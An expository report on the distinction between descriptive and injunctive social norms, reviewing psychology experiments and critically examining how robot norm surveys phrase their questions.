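# Descriptive and Injunctive Norms in Surveys That Teach Robots Social Norms

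## Two kinds of norm: what people do and what people approve

A social norm is an informal rule about how to behave in a given situation, but people use the word "norm" for two things that can differ. Psychologists call what most people do, or what others believe they do, the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of, or seem to, the injunctive norm. Suppose that in a shared office kitchen most people leave their dirty mugs in the sink, though nearly all of them think everyone ought to wash their mugs. Leaving the mug is then the descriptive norm, while washing it is the injunctive norm.

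A robot working in that kitchen would need to know both. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that robots entering human communities have to conform to the norms of those communities, and that nobody yet has a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. One remedy is a robot norm survey, in which researchers present a setting such as a library or a board room and ask which actions people there expect, allow or forbid. They then build the answers into a norm base, a set of norms, each with its context, that the robot consults when it plans. The aim is for the robot to follow rules that the people around it would recognise as their own. Whether the survey achieves that depends on which kind of norm the respondents had in mind. If they reported the mugs in the sink only as a fact about the office, and the designer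 stored their answer as a rule, the robot will leave mugs in the sink and may even put them there itself.

### Separate motives

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew the distinction in its present form in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). Critics thought the idea of a social norm was too vague and contradictory to predict anything. They replied that researchers had lumped together two kinds of norm that motivate people for different reasons.

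A descriptive norm works as information. If most people in a place do something, it is probably sensible to do it there, and copying them saves the trouble of working it out. People copy others even when nobody would care whether they did, as when they look up at the sky because a crowd is looking up. An injunctive norm works through the prospect of other people's approval or disapproval. *Guilt Enhances the Persuasive Effects of Injunctive But Not Descriptive Social Norms* (Jacobson, Jacobson and Reid, 2021) found that guilt made injunctive norms more persuasive but not descriptive ones, as one would expect if the two kinds draw on separate motives.

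The two kinds of norm are easy to confuse because they usually agree. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) give the example of a library, where most people speak quietly, which is a descriptive norm. Most people also think that library visitors ought to be quiet, which is an injunctive norm. Respondents to a survey about libraries would therefore answer "be quiet" whichever question they thought they were answering, so a good result for the library is no evidence that the survey would work for the kitchen.

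Cialdini and colleagues also claimed that a norm affects behaviour mainly when something has brought it to mind. If the two kinds of norm conflict, drawing attention to one should therefore shift behaviour towards that one only. Littering was a convenient test because people widely disapprove of it and newcomers can see from the litter on the ground what others have done.

### The littering experiments

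The participants in Study 1 were 139 hospital visitors walking back to their cars in a parking garage. The experimenters had either littered the floor with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups or cleared it completely. A few seconds after leaving the elevator, each visitor met a confederate (an accomplice of the researchers), who either dropped a large handbill on the floor or walked past without dropping one. The visitor then found an identical handbill under their windshield wiper. The garage had no bins, so visitors could only take the handbill with them or drop it.

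On one windy day of Study 1, the scattered litter blew against a wall and lay in a neat line, as if someone had swept it. Almost nobody littered that day, even after watching the confederate do so. Cialdini and colleagues guessed that visitors had taken the apparent sweeping as a sign of disapproval, and they tested this in Study 4 with 127 new visitors to the garage. This time there was always a lot of litter on the floor, either scattered or swept into three large piles. The percentages of people who littered in the two studies were as follows.

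| State of the floor | Confederate walked past | Confederate littered |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: clean | 14% | 6% |
| Study 1: littered | 32% | 54% |
| Study 4: litter swept into piles | 29% | 18% |
| Study 4: litter scattered | 33% | 45% |

Across both columns of Study 1, 41% of people littered on a littered floor and 11% on a clean one, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The gap was significant in each column, and significantly wider after the confederate had drawn attention to the floor. In Study 4, sweeping the litter into piles significantly reduced littering when the confederate littered (18% against 45%) but made no detectable difference when the confederate walked past (29% against 33%). The difference between these two effects was also significant.

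The comparisons along each row are weaker. None of the four is significant by itself, including the rise from 32% to 54%, the fall from 14% to 6%, and both shifts in Study 4. The fall on the clean floor matters most to the theory, because simple imitation would predict a rise. The researchers thought littering on a clean floor was already too rare to drop much further, and they ran two more experiments on this effect. On a path in an amusement park, 18% of visitors littered when the ground was clean and 10% when a single handbill lay on it, but this difference was also not significant. In a women's dormitory with 484 participants, littering fell significantly, from 10.7% to 3.6%, when a lone piece of watermelon rind lay by the mailboxes.

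Study 4 is the most similar to the kitchen example. Both conditions had the same amount of litter, so the evidence about what people commonly do was much the same, but in one condition the litter was swept into piles, a sign that somebody minded it. Cialdini and colleagues concede that they could not check what their participants were attending to, and that people may not copy someone who litters beside swept piles simply because that person looks obnoxious. So they dropped the litterer from their last experiment and left handbills on cars outside a public library. Among drivers whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% threw it on the ground, compared with 25% of those whose handbill invited them to an art museum. Littering rates for messages about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in between, and were lower the closer other students had rated the norm to the one against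 littering.

The finding that people litter less in clean surroundings has held up well. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the experiments, by Bergquist and colleagues in 2021, with mixed results. People again littered less in clean surroundings, but a single piece of litter had the opposite effect from the one first reported and seems to increase littering, as common sense would suggest. In *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social*, Bateson, Callow and colleagues (2013) put leaflets on bicycles at Newcastle University and observed what 620 cyclists did with them. Litter on the ground raised littering significantly in their main analysis (p = 0.040) but only marginally once they allowed for the number of bystanders (p = 0.086), with estimates of 30% with litter and 23% without.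 This difference is much smaller than the one in the parking garage. In *The power of a bad example*, Dur and Vollaard (2015) had the streets of a residential area cleaned far less often for three months. Some residents began to tidy up after themselves, but this was outweighed by an increase in littering.

The claim about attention has less independent support. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) found in three experiments with 552 adults that people obeyed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it, but the research team was largely the original one. For a norm survey, the simpler result is enough. Drivers in one garage littered at rates from 6% to 54% within the same few days, and society's view of littering is unlikely to have changed in that time.

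Reviews of the wider literature suggest that neither kind of norm can substitute for the other. *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis of 572 articles from 56 countries. Descriptive and injunctive norms influenced environmentally friendly behaviour about equally strongly, but norms that people had internalised predicted it better than either. The chapter also describes a study of household electricity in which some frugal households began to use more after learning that they were below the average, treating the average as a target.

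How common a behavior is can also affect how openly people object to it. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which an actor littered in front of commuters. Commuters directly challenged the actor in nearly 8% of incidents where the surroundings were clean, but in fewer than 3% where the researchers had piled refuse bags around the bin. Someone who measured disapproval by counting challenges would have found less of it in the dirty surroundings, though commuters there may have privately disapproved just as much.

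### Bicchieri's account

Cialdini classifies norms by what a group does and what it approves. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts with the individual and asks why that person follows a practice. She asks because she wants to know how to change harmful practices, and two villages can behave the same way for reasons that call for different remedies.

She builds her account from beliefs. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) sorts beliefs by whether they are about other people and whether they are normative, that is, about what someone ought to do. These two distinctions give four kinds of belief, shown here for the habit of queuing at a counter.

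| | Not about other people | About other people |
|---|---|---|
| Not normative | Factual belief: "Queues get people served in order of arrival." | Empirical expectation: "The customers here stand in line." |
| Normative | Personal normative belief: "People ought to stand in line." | Normative expectation: "The customers here think people ought to stand in line." |

Surveys most easily go wrong in the bottom row. A personal normative belief is one's own view, while a normative expectation is a belief about other people's views, and the two can differ across a whole population. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s. All of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. When most people misjudge what most others privately think, psychologists call it pluralistic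 ignorance.

The word "ought" is also ambiguous. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2016) imagines two women who both answer yes when a survey asks whether a wife should refrain from adultery. One thinks adultery is unwise because adulterers always get caught. The other thinks it is a breach of trust, whether or not anyone finds out. The survey records the same answer for both, even though only the second woman is expressing an obligation and the first would change her answer if detection became unlikely.

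Beliefs alone do not make people act, so Bicchieri adds preferences. By a preference she means a disposition to choose something, which is different from liking it. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense. She calls a preference conditional when a person would follow a rule only if others follow it, or only if others think one should. The others who matter are the person's reference network, and they may live far away. She mentions a man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and still followed only the honour code of his village in Pakistan.

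In Bicchieri's account, a rule for a type of situation, such as waiting one's turn at a busy counter, is a social norm in a population if enough of that population meets the following conditions.

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this type of situation.
2. They prefer to follow the rule in such situations, on condition that both of these expectations hold:
   - they believe that enough other people follow it (the empirical expectation);
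   - they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it (the normative expectation). For some people this is sufficient. Others must also believe that those people want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

*Diagnosing Norms* words the normative expectation more strictly, requiring a person to believe that most people in their reference network think one ought to conform. Both versions require the person to hold both expectations.

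The conditions apply to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Writing a player's own move first, a narrowly selfish player ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD. Such a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two of them end up at DD, although both would prefer CC. In Bicchieri's model, players who follow a norm of cooperation and whose two expectations hold rank the outcomes CC > DD > DC > CD instead. Each player now does best by matching the other's move. The norm has turned the conflict into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, CC and DD, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach.

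This explains why cooperation in repeated laboratory games often starts high and collapses once a few players defect. The players who then give up may still think cooperating is right, but they no longer expect others to do it. Likewise, a person may leave a mug in the kitchen sink because it is already full of mugs, while still thinking that everyone should wash up.

This also means that a norm can exist without anyone following it. Bicchieri distinguishes people who would follow a rule if their expectations held from people who follow it because their expectations do hold. The norm exists if enough people would follow it under that condition, even if none of them actually do. One of her examples is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They had norms of sharing and returning favours, but they went to great lengths to avoid situations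 in which those norms would bind them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and they hunted alone and in secret. An observer counting acts of sharing would have seen few or none, even though the norms were the reason for this secrecy.

Bicchieri's other categories lack some of the conditions that define a social norm. A custom doesn't depend on any expectations about others. People put up umbrellas because it is raining, and would do so even if everyone else got wet. A convention, such as driving on the right, depends on what others do, but nobody needs to feel a duty to follow it because drivers already want to avoid a crash. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly because no one wanted to keep left once everyone else was expected to keep right. People follow a moral rule out of personal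 conviction, and at least in principle, neither the conduct nor the opinions of others are a reason to comply.

Bicchieri and colleagues use child marriage to show that the same practice can be followed for different reasons. It may be a response to costs, if fathers marry off their daughters early because dowries rise with a bride's age. It is a custom if families do it because they were brought up to, even if no one remembers why. It is a moral rule if fathers are themselves convinced that girls must be chaste and protected. It is a social norm if they act because other families do the same and think it right, whatever they privately believe. The rate of early marriage could be identical in all four cases, so the researchers want surveys to ask about each kind of belief separately.

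Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" only for practices that people follow because they believe others do, such as fashions and conventions. This excludes carrying umbrellas, and she warns readers that her usage is unconventional. From here on, this report uses Cialdini's broader sense, in which any common behaviour is a descriptive norm, whatever the reason people do it. This sense suits surveys better, because a respondent who reports that people carry umbrellas has not said why they do.

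### An objection about scope

Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, accept much of this but think it covers only a small part of the subject. In their view, people have psychological machinery for learning the rules of their group, much as they learn its language. Children as young as three look for signs that a rule governs a behaviour and try to infer the rule. Once a person has truly acquired a norm, her motive to follow it is intrinsic and does not depend on her beliefs about what others do or think. She complies because it is the right thing to do, and she feels an urge to punish those who do not. Other motives can override both impulses, so people still break norms they have acquired.

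If this is right, Bicchieri defines social norms too narrowly. She treats compliance that does not depend on others as the mark of a moral rule. Kelly and Davis reply that people also follow rules of etiquette, grammar, religion and logic in this way, and few would call all of those moral. They also find it odd to separate customs and traditions from norms, since both are full of rules about how to take part properly. For them, a norm is social because people learn it from one another. They accept Bicchieri's account of the norms that fit her conditions, which they see as an important subset of social norms.

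The objection has force against using conditional preference to test what counts as a norm. Plenty of people would keep queuing in a room full of queue-jumpers, and it would be strange to conclude that queuing is not a social norm for them. The objection has much less force against the table of beliefs, because someone who queues for the sake of queuing still has views about what other customers do and what they think, and a survey can ask about each. Kelly and Davis say outright that a behaviour is not a norm merely because it is statistically normal, and they tie norms more closely to reward and punishment than Bicchieri does. If neither reward nor punishment helps to explain why a pattern is common, they suspect that no norm lies behind it.

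Imitation is one way that common conduct turns into obligation. People tend to imitate what most of their peers do, and they acquire norms in the same way, so a widespread habit is more likely to become a rule. A newcomer to a shared kitchen who sees people leave mugs in the sink for a month may come to think that this is how things ought to be done there.

### Milk in coffee, and the queue

Robot designers need a definition of a norm that they can turn into data, and Malle and colleagues offer one that combines the two kinds. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand this of each other. These demands vary in strength, from suggesting an action to insisting on it.

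A coffee shop shows why a norm involves both what people do and what they approve. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so taking milk is a common preference rather than a norm. Lining up to order is a norm because customers do it and also require it of each other. A robot barista that learned only from how often people do each thing could not tell these apart. It might insist on milk for a customer who takes coffee black, or treat lining up as a popular habit that it could ignore to save time.

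Like Bicchieri and unlike Kelly and Davis, Malle and colleagues do not make punishment part of the definition. They can imagine a community that has never needed sanctions to uphold some norm, and they see no reason to call it any less of a norm. Unlike Bicchieri, they require that enough people actually comply, so neither the Ik's norm of sharing nor washing up in the office kitchen would qualify. Leaving mugs unwashed would not qualify either, since nobody demands it. By this definition the kitchen has no norm about mugs, while Bicchieri could say that it has one which people are not currently following, if enough of them would wash up on the understanding that the others did too.

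The disagreement affects what a designer should store. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that compliance and demand are closely related but can change separately. They note that when a community's norms are changing, strong demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to fall, and that many people may comply with a norm because it benefits them, even if demand for it is modest. A robot that deletes a rule once compliance drops below a threshold would discard the washing-up rule when people in the office were most annoyed about unwashed dishes.

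## What robot norm surveys ask

A designer can store compliance and demand separately only if a survey has collected them separately. The surveys by Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz, Vasanth Sarathy and their collaborators are a good place to check whether this happens, because these researchers define a norm by both features, intend the results for robots, and have published the exact wording of their questions.

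### Listing actions and judging them

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe two online experiments. In the first, on norm generation, 100 people each saw four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach or a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as came to mind. Some participants listed what one is "allowed" to do there (permissions), some what one is "not allowed" to do (prohibitions), and the rest what one is "supposed" to do (prescriptions). These were the most common permissions for two of the scenes.

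| Library | Named by | Jogging path | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading | 84% | walking | 87% |
| studying | 68% | running | 87% |
| sitting | 47% | jogging | 53% |
| checking out books | 47% | talking | 53% |
| using computers | 32% | listening to music | 33% |
| learning | 32% | biking | 27% |
| being quiet | 32% | looking at birds | 27% |

Each percentage is based on very few people. The 100 participants were divided among three questions and two sets of pictures, which leaves about 17 for each list. The library percentages are consistent with 16, 13, 9 and 6 people out of 19.

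In the second experiment, on norm detection, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were local actions, the ones that people in the first experiment had listed most often for that scene. The other seven were imported from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the imported permissions included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and washing hands (from a public bathroom). Each participant answered the same type of question throughout, in one of two wordings:

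- for permissions, "Are you allowed to do this here?" or "Are you permitted to do this here?";
- for prohibitions, "Are you not allowed to do this here?" or "Are you forbidden to do this here?";
- for prescriptions, "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Should you do this here?"

On average, people accepted local permissions 97.2% of the time and imported ones 66.1% of the time. The gap was widest in the library, where one would expect strict rules (99% against 43%), and smaller on the jogging path (99% against 75%). Within each pair, the wording made no difference to the results.

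Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) reported on prescriptions and prohibitions in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. From lists made by 80 people, they took the ten most-named actions of each type for each of eight scenes. Seventy of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one scene's list, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Another 100 people then judged local and imported actions for four scenes. The table shows their answers beside the 2017 figures for permissions, with ranges where the two wordings gave slightly different results.

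| Share answering yes | Permissions (2017) | Prescriptions (2020) | Prohibitions (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local actions | 97.2% | 92–93% | 77–82% |
| Imported actions | 66.1% | 48–52% | 70–72% |

*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. Its figures are close to these, but it uses the same eight scenes, again starts from 360 recruits in the detection task, and again finds that 87.5% of prescriptions belong to a single scene. The reports probably share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2021 paper also adds a new generation study, discussed below, with 120 people per question type.

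### What a "yes" can mean

All of these questions are injunctive in form. They use words about permission and duty, and none is about what people in the scene actually do. Someone who has often seen people eat in libraries can still answer that eating is forbidden there. If respondents take the questions at face value, the surveys record injunctive norms but not whether people follow them.

The questions are ambiguous because they leave out who allows or forbids the behavior. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a library where someone eats in an armchair despite a sign against food and drink. Asked whether eating is allowed there, a respondent might say no because of the sign, no because he finds it inconsiderate, or yes because the other readers don't seem to mind. The first answer reports a posted rule, the second a personal normative belief, and the third a belief about other people's views.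 The personal views of the Oregon landlords in the previous section differed widely from their beliefs about others' views, and an impersonal question would not have separated the two.

Malle has used a clearer wording elsewhere, though for a different purpose. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020) had people imagine joining a new community and hearing someone there call an action "expected", "barred" and so on. They rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community wants its members to perform the action, or tries to deter them from it. "Suggested" averaged 5.4, "expected" 8.9 and "required" 10.3. The result for "expected" is encouraging because the word can also express a mere forecast, yet people read it as a strong demand when the question described a community that wants something of its members. But these participants were rating the strength of words, which doesn't require deciding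 what is expected in a particular library.

"Supposed to" is also ambiguous. It can state a duty, as in "you're supposed to pay before you leave", or describe what a place is for and what people typically do there, as in "you're supposed to relax on holiday". Some of the surveys' examples look more like the second. In 2020 Malle and colleagues gave putting on sunscreen as an example of the norms that people generated, and in 2021 Malle and colleagues illustrated the question "Are you supposed to do this here?" with swimming. Nobody demands that beachgoers swim, so by the researchers' own definition swimming at the beach is a common preference, like taking milk in coffee, and not a norm. Putting on sunscreen is a matter of prudence, like avoiding adultery for fear of getting caught.

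This suggests that answers about permissions and prescriptions mix injunctive norms with knowledge of what people usually do in a place, although the researchers do not share this interpretation. The two library experiments offer some support. In the first, 84% of people listed reading as allowed and only 32% listed using computers. In the second, people accepted 99% of the library's local permissions, including using computers, so the gap between 84% and 32% is very unlikely to reflect a difference in approval. More likely it reflects how quickly each activity comes to mind, which probably depends on how typical it is of libraries. Being quiet, the only listed action that librarians are known to insist on, was among the least named, and people who did name it listed it seventh or eighth on average. But a question about permissions gave people little reason to think of being quiet, since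 libraries require it.

The high acceptance of imported prescriptions suggests the same thing. It would be odd if about half of the duties that belong to beaches, restaurants and harvests also held in unrelated places. The acceptance makes more sense if people were judging whether an action would be normal or sensible there. Malle and colleagues offer a milder explanation, that norms from one context may still apply more weakly in another. They also mention a 1983 study in which Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway had participants list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes, a task much like norm generation. Tversky and Hemenway treated the lists as evidence of how people sort scenes into categories. Malle and colleagues think such lists reveal norms as well, but it is hard to tell from the lists alone how much they reflect norms rather than scene categories.

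### The best reply

The 2021 generation study contains the strongest evidence against this interpretation. Malle and colleagues tried "should", "obligated" and "required" for prescriptions and found the same pattern of results for all three. If participants had been listing typical activities, the stronger words should have changed their lists, because people may say one is "supposed to" swim at the beach, but few would call it an obligation. The researchers also asked some participants what they would want to do in each scene and others what came to mind. Wishes overlapped with prescriptions but were clearly distinguishable, while free associations were very different. In the restaurant scene, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations.

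The answers also show that people distinguish duties from permissions. They said yes to imported actions less often under "supposed to" than under "allowed" (51% versus 65% in the 2021 figures), as expected if a duty is harder to establish. Half of the prescriptions among each scene's five most named were missing from its ten most-named permissions.

This reply rules out the idea that respondents only report their wishes or whatever the picture reminds them of. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they report common behaviour, because nobody was asked, as a control, what people usually do in each scene. A picture of a restaurant may remind people of wine glasses and candles, which are not actions, so answers can differ from free associations and still closely match typical conduct. The similar results for "should", "obligated" and "required" are better evidence, but they concern how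 many actions people listed, how far they agreed and how specific the lists were to each scene. Lists could be alike in all these ways and still contain different actions.

The prohibition questions are least open to the objection, since hardly anyone calls an action forbidden just because it is rare. But they were also the worst at distinguishing scenes. This could further support the interpretation above, that people know in detail what each place is for but few prohibitions are specific to it. Malle and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memory. They suggest that a scene brings prescriptions to mind at once because these tell a person what to do, whereas a prohibition becomes useful only when someone is considering the forbidden act. They point out that a beach may need a rule about nudity but not one about murder. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the data.

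Researchers' use of the word "prevalence" adds another confusion. In 2019 Malle and colleagues reported that the eight most-named norms for various scenes had "prevalence rates" between 94% and 21%. In 2020 they wrote that the share of people who judge a norm applicable to a context "indexes prevalence". Both papers, however, define prevalence as the extent to which a community obeys the norm. That would be a compliance rate, but the experiments measured agreement rates. In the office kitchen, nearly everyone would answer yes to "Should you wash your mug here?", and a designer who read this as prevalence would expect nearly everyone to wash their mug, even though the question doesn't measure what people do.

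### Five questions about a phone

To see the differences, suppose that a library has a sign against phones, but staff ignore it and most visitors text at their desks. Ana, a regular visitor, knows all this. She sees nothing wrong with texting but believes that most other visitors disapprove of it. A researcher could ask her five questions about texting in the library.

| Question | Ana's answer | What the answer establishes |
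|---|---|---|
| "Are you allowed to use your phone here?" | No if she thinks of the sign, yes if she thinks of the staff | That something counts for or against it, but not what |
| "Does the library have a rule against using phones?" | Yes | Her knowledge of an official rule, whether or not anyone keeps it or cares about it |
| "Do most visitors use their phones here?" | Yes | Her empirical expectation, which is evidence of the descriptive norm |
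| "Do you think visitors ought to leave their phones alone?" | No | Her personal normative belief |
| "Do most visitors think that people ought to leave their phones alone?" | Yes | Her normative expectation, which may be wrong |

The first question uses the survey's wording, and it is the only one Ana could honestly answer either way. The other four have definite answers, but those answers differ, so no single stored value can represent them all.

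If every visitor were like Ana, answers to the fourth question would show that nobody objects to texting, and answers to the fifth would show that everyone believes the others object. Together, these answers would reveal pluralistic ignorance. The first question might hide it by producing a majority for "not allowed". A robot that acted on that majority would enforce a rule that no visitor wants but that each thinks the others want.

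How a survey describes the act matters too. Sarathy and colleagues begin with the example of someone whose phone rings in a library. The person answers, whispers "hold on", and takes the call outside. Talking on the phone in the library breaks a norm, but a brief whisper does not, so a robot would learn little about calls from Ana's answers about texting.

### Recent surveys, 2024 to 2026

Malle's group asked what a person may do in a scene and planned to give the answers to a robot. Most newer surveys ask about the robot itself. This probably makes respondents less likely to confuse what is acceptable with what is common, since most have no robot at home and can hardly report what robots usually do there. They may still rely on human habits, such as not vacuuming while guests are in the room.

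Robot norm surveys usually have people rate how "appropriate" an action is. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of such ratings, MannersDB and MannersDB+. People looked at simulated home scenes and rated, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"), robot actions such as vacuuming, carrying warm food or starting a conversation. In one of Malle's studies of norm strength, "appropriate" was the weakest of four levels of prescription, just above "optional" and well below "required", while "inappropriate" was a moderate prohibition. A low score therefore shows that people disapprove of an action, but a high score shows only that they welcome it. A robot could learn from these ratings when to stop vacuuming, but it would have trouble learning that it must help someone who has fallen.

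The scores are personal views, but earlier work averaged them into one score per scene, as though they measured a shared norm. In *StARS* (2026), Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues instead treat each person's scores in MannersDB+ as individual preferences, much as a film website treats its users' ratings, and predict what each person would say. They count 9,238 annotations from 444 people, with about three annotations per scene. (Doğan and colleagues give 9,238 as the number of people.) Averaging personal views is a reasonable way to estimate what a group approves of, but three raters per scene are very few. For comparison, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 everyday human behaviours are in 15 situations, with about 40 ratings for each combination.

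Doğan and colleagues also asked a rarer kind of question, whether other people would agree about how appropriate the robot's actions were. Groups of nine and eleven people answered it for a sample of 100 scenes. Their answers are beliefs about other people's opinions, which makes them similar to normative expectations. They are not normative expectations, however, because someone can predict agreement without saying what people would agree on.

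Annotators for *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) labelled a robot's possible next actions "proper", "improper" or "invalid". At least three people judged each action, and the researchers call the majority judgement social consensus. The question is injunctive, but the way they chose annotators weakens the claim to consensus. Candidates had to have strong academic records and know about recent work on robots, and they took a 20-item test. The researchers formed provisional answers by majority vote, had an expert adjust them, and kept the candidates who best matched the result. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) was more selective. Its researchers recruited students familiar with such robots and removed those whose agreement scores fell below the group average. Eight remained, and four of them judged each video. The researchers then excluded actions on which agreement was too low. To reduce cultural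 bias, they used only Chinese annotators and videos of Chinese people. This is sensible, but eight like-minded students are a small and unrepresentative sample of any culture, and their high agreement is partly a result of how they were selected.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 432 American adults rated how far each party in a relationship, such as teacher and student, should or should not show care, exercise hierarchy and so on. Some considered two humans, and others considered a human and a superintelligent AI. The question uses the word "should" and is the most plainly injunctive of the recent ones. It records the respondents' own views of what ought to happen.

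*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) infers norms from participants' choices instead of asking about them directly. Participants read a short scene in which a human gives a robot an instruction, such as "hand me the spatula", and choose which object the speaker means. If they choose the clean spatula, the researchers take this as a sign that the norm of cooking with clean tools guided them. Participants therefore do not have to interpret the word "should". But they could also choose the clean spatula because cooks usually want one, so the method cannot distinguish injunctive norms from descriptive ones.

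An older survey came closer to asking about both kinds of norm. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people about a self-driving golf cart moving among pedestrians in a shopping mall or an airport. Despite the title, most of the questions are about how safe people would feel and which behaviour they would prefer. But in one scenario, participants rated "I think this behaviour is appropriate" and "I would not have expected this behaviour" as separate statements, so they could report that a manoeuvre surprised them and that they approved of it. The second statement covers only what participants expected of the self-driving cart, and no question covers how human drivers of such carts behave.

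## How respondents mix the common with the right

Asking separately about what people do and what they approve of, as the golf cart survey partly did, helps only if respondents distinguish the two when they answer. Experiments over the past decade suggest they often don't. People who learn that an act is common tend to infer that others approve of it, and people who think an act is good tend to assume it is common. Respondents can therefore answer a question that says "ought" based on what they have seen people do.

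Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, doubted that people keep the two kinds of norm as distinct as psychologists do. In an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key, participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". This is weak evidence by itself, since people may link the two ideas only because common behavior is usually moral. But in further experiments participants inferred that common acts were obligatory and that obligatory acts were common, and when recalling statements they confused what people do with what people should do. The recall errors matter for surveys because a respondent may have learned that people in an office take their shoes off and remember it as a rule that they should.

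### From common to right

The most detailed measurements come from six online studies with 2,671 people, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024). In five of the studies, participants read about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. After some trivia questions, they read the same scenes again, were told that either 80% or 20% of the people there were doing the act described, and gave new ratings. The table shows how far the ratings of negative acts moved, in standard deviations, pooled over the five studies. (Ratings of positive acts were already near the top of the scale.) Psychologists usually call a shift of 0.2 standard deviations small and a shift of 0.8 large.

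| Question | After "80% do it" | After "20% do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do others think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you think it is? | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that most people did something made participants much more confident that others approved of it, but barely changed their own moral views. Asking more explicitly about what others thought was right did not reduce the effect. In two of the studies, the researchers asked to what extent "other people think you should" do the thing. The shifts of the 80% and 20% groups differed by 28 to 30 points on this question, compared with 24 to 30 points on the question about approval.

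Participants linked what is common with what is right even before they heard any percentages. Their ratings of how strongly others think people should do something correlated at 0.73 with their ratings of how many people do it, but at only 0.61 with their own moral views of it. A correlation cannot show which belief came first, but a designer who collected only the "should" ratings would have had a fairly good measure of how common participants thought each behavior was.

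If participants who had just read "80%" had simply moved the slider towards 80, they should have done the same with the slider for their own moral view. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, also found the effect without giving any percentages. Their 144 participants read about Noah, a student who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of a story, Noah sees the same woman at the bus stop every day, always wearing sunglasses. In the other, he sees a different woman in sunglasses each day, so only the number of people changes, not the number of sightings. Other stories involved good or bad acts.

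When ten different people performed the act, participants judged it acceptable to the locals 72% of the time, compared with 62% when one person performed it ten times. This held for good, neutral and bad acts. The rate at which participants themselves found the act acceptable rose only from 61% to 64%, and the rise was significant only for neutral acts. Endress and Ahmed suggest that people have firmer opinions about good and bad acts and so are less willing to revise them. This is plausible, but the difference in the rise between neutral and other acts was significant only in their pilot study.

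It would also help explain why some experiments have found larger effects on people's own morals. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments and found that people judged both altruistic and selfish behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes how participants watched others play a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or invest it for the benefit of the whole group, and judged the players' choices after every round. Few people arrive with a settled view on how much to contribute to strangers in a laboratory game, whereas nearly everyone has one about cheating on tests. Even so, participants considered altruism more moral than selfishness.

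The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021) used survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People tended to rate behaviours as more justified when they thought them more common. These data are correlational, so they are equally compatible with people who cheat on their taxes convincing themselves that everyone does it.

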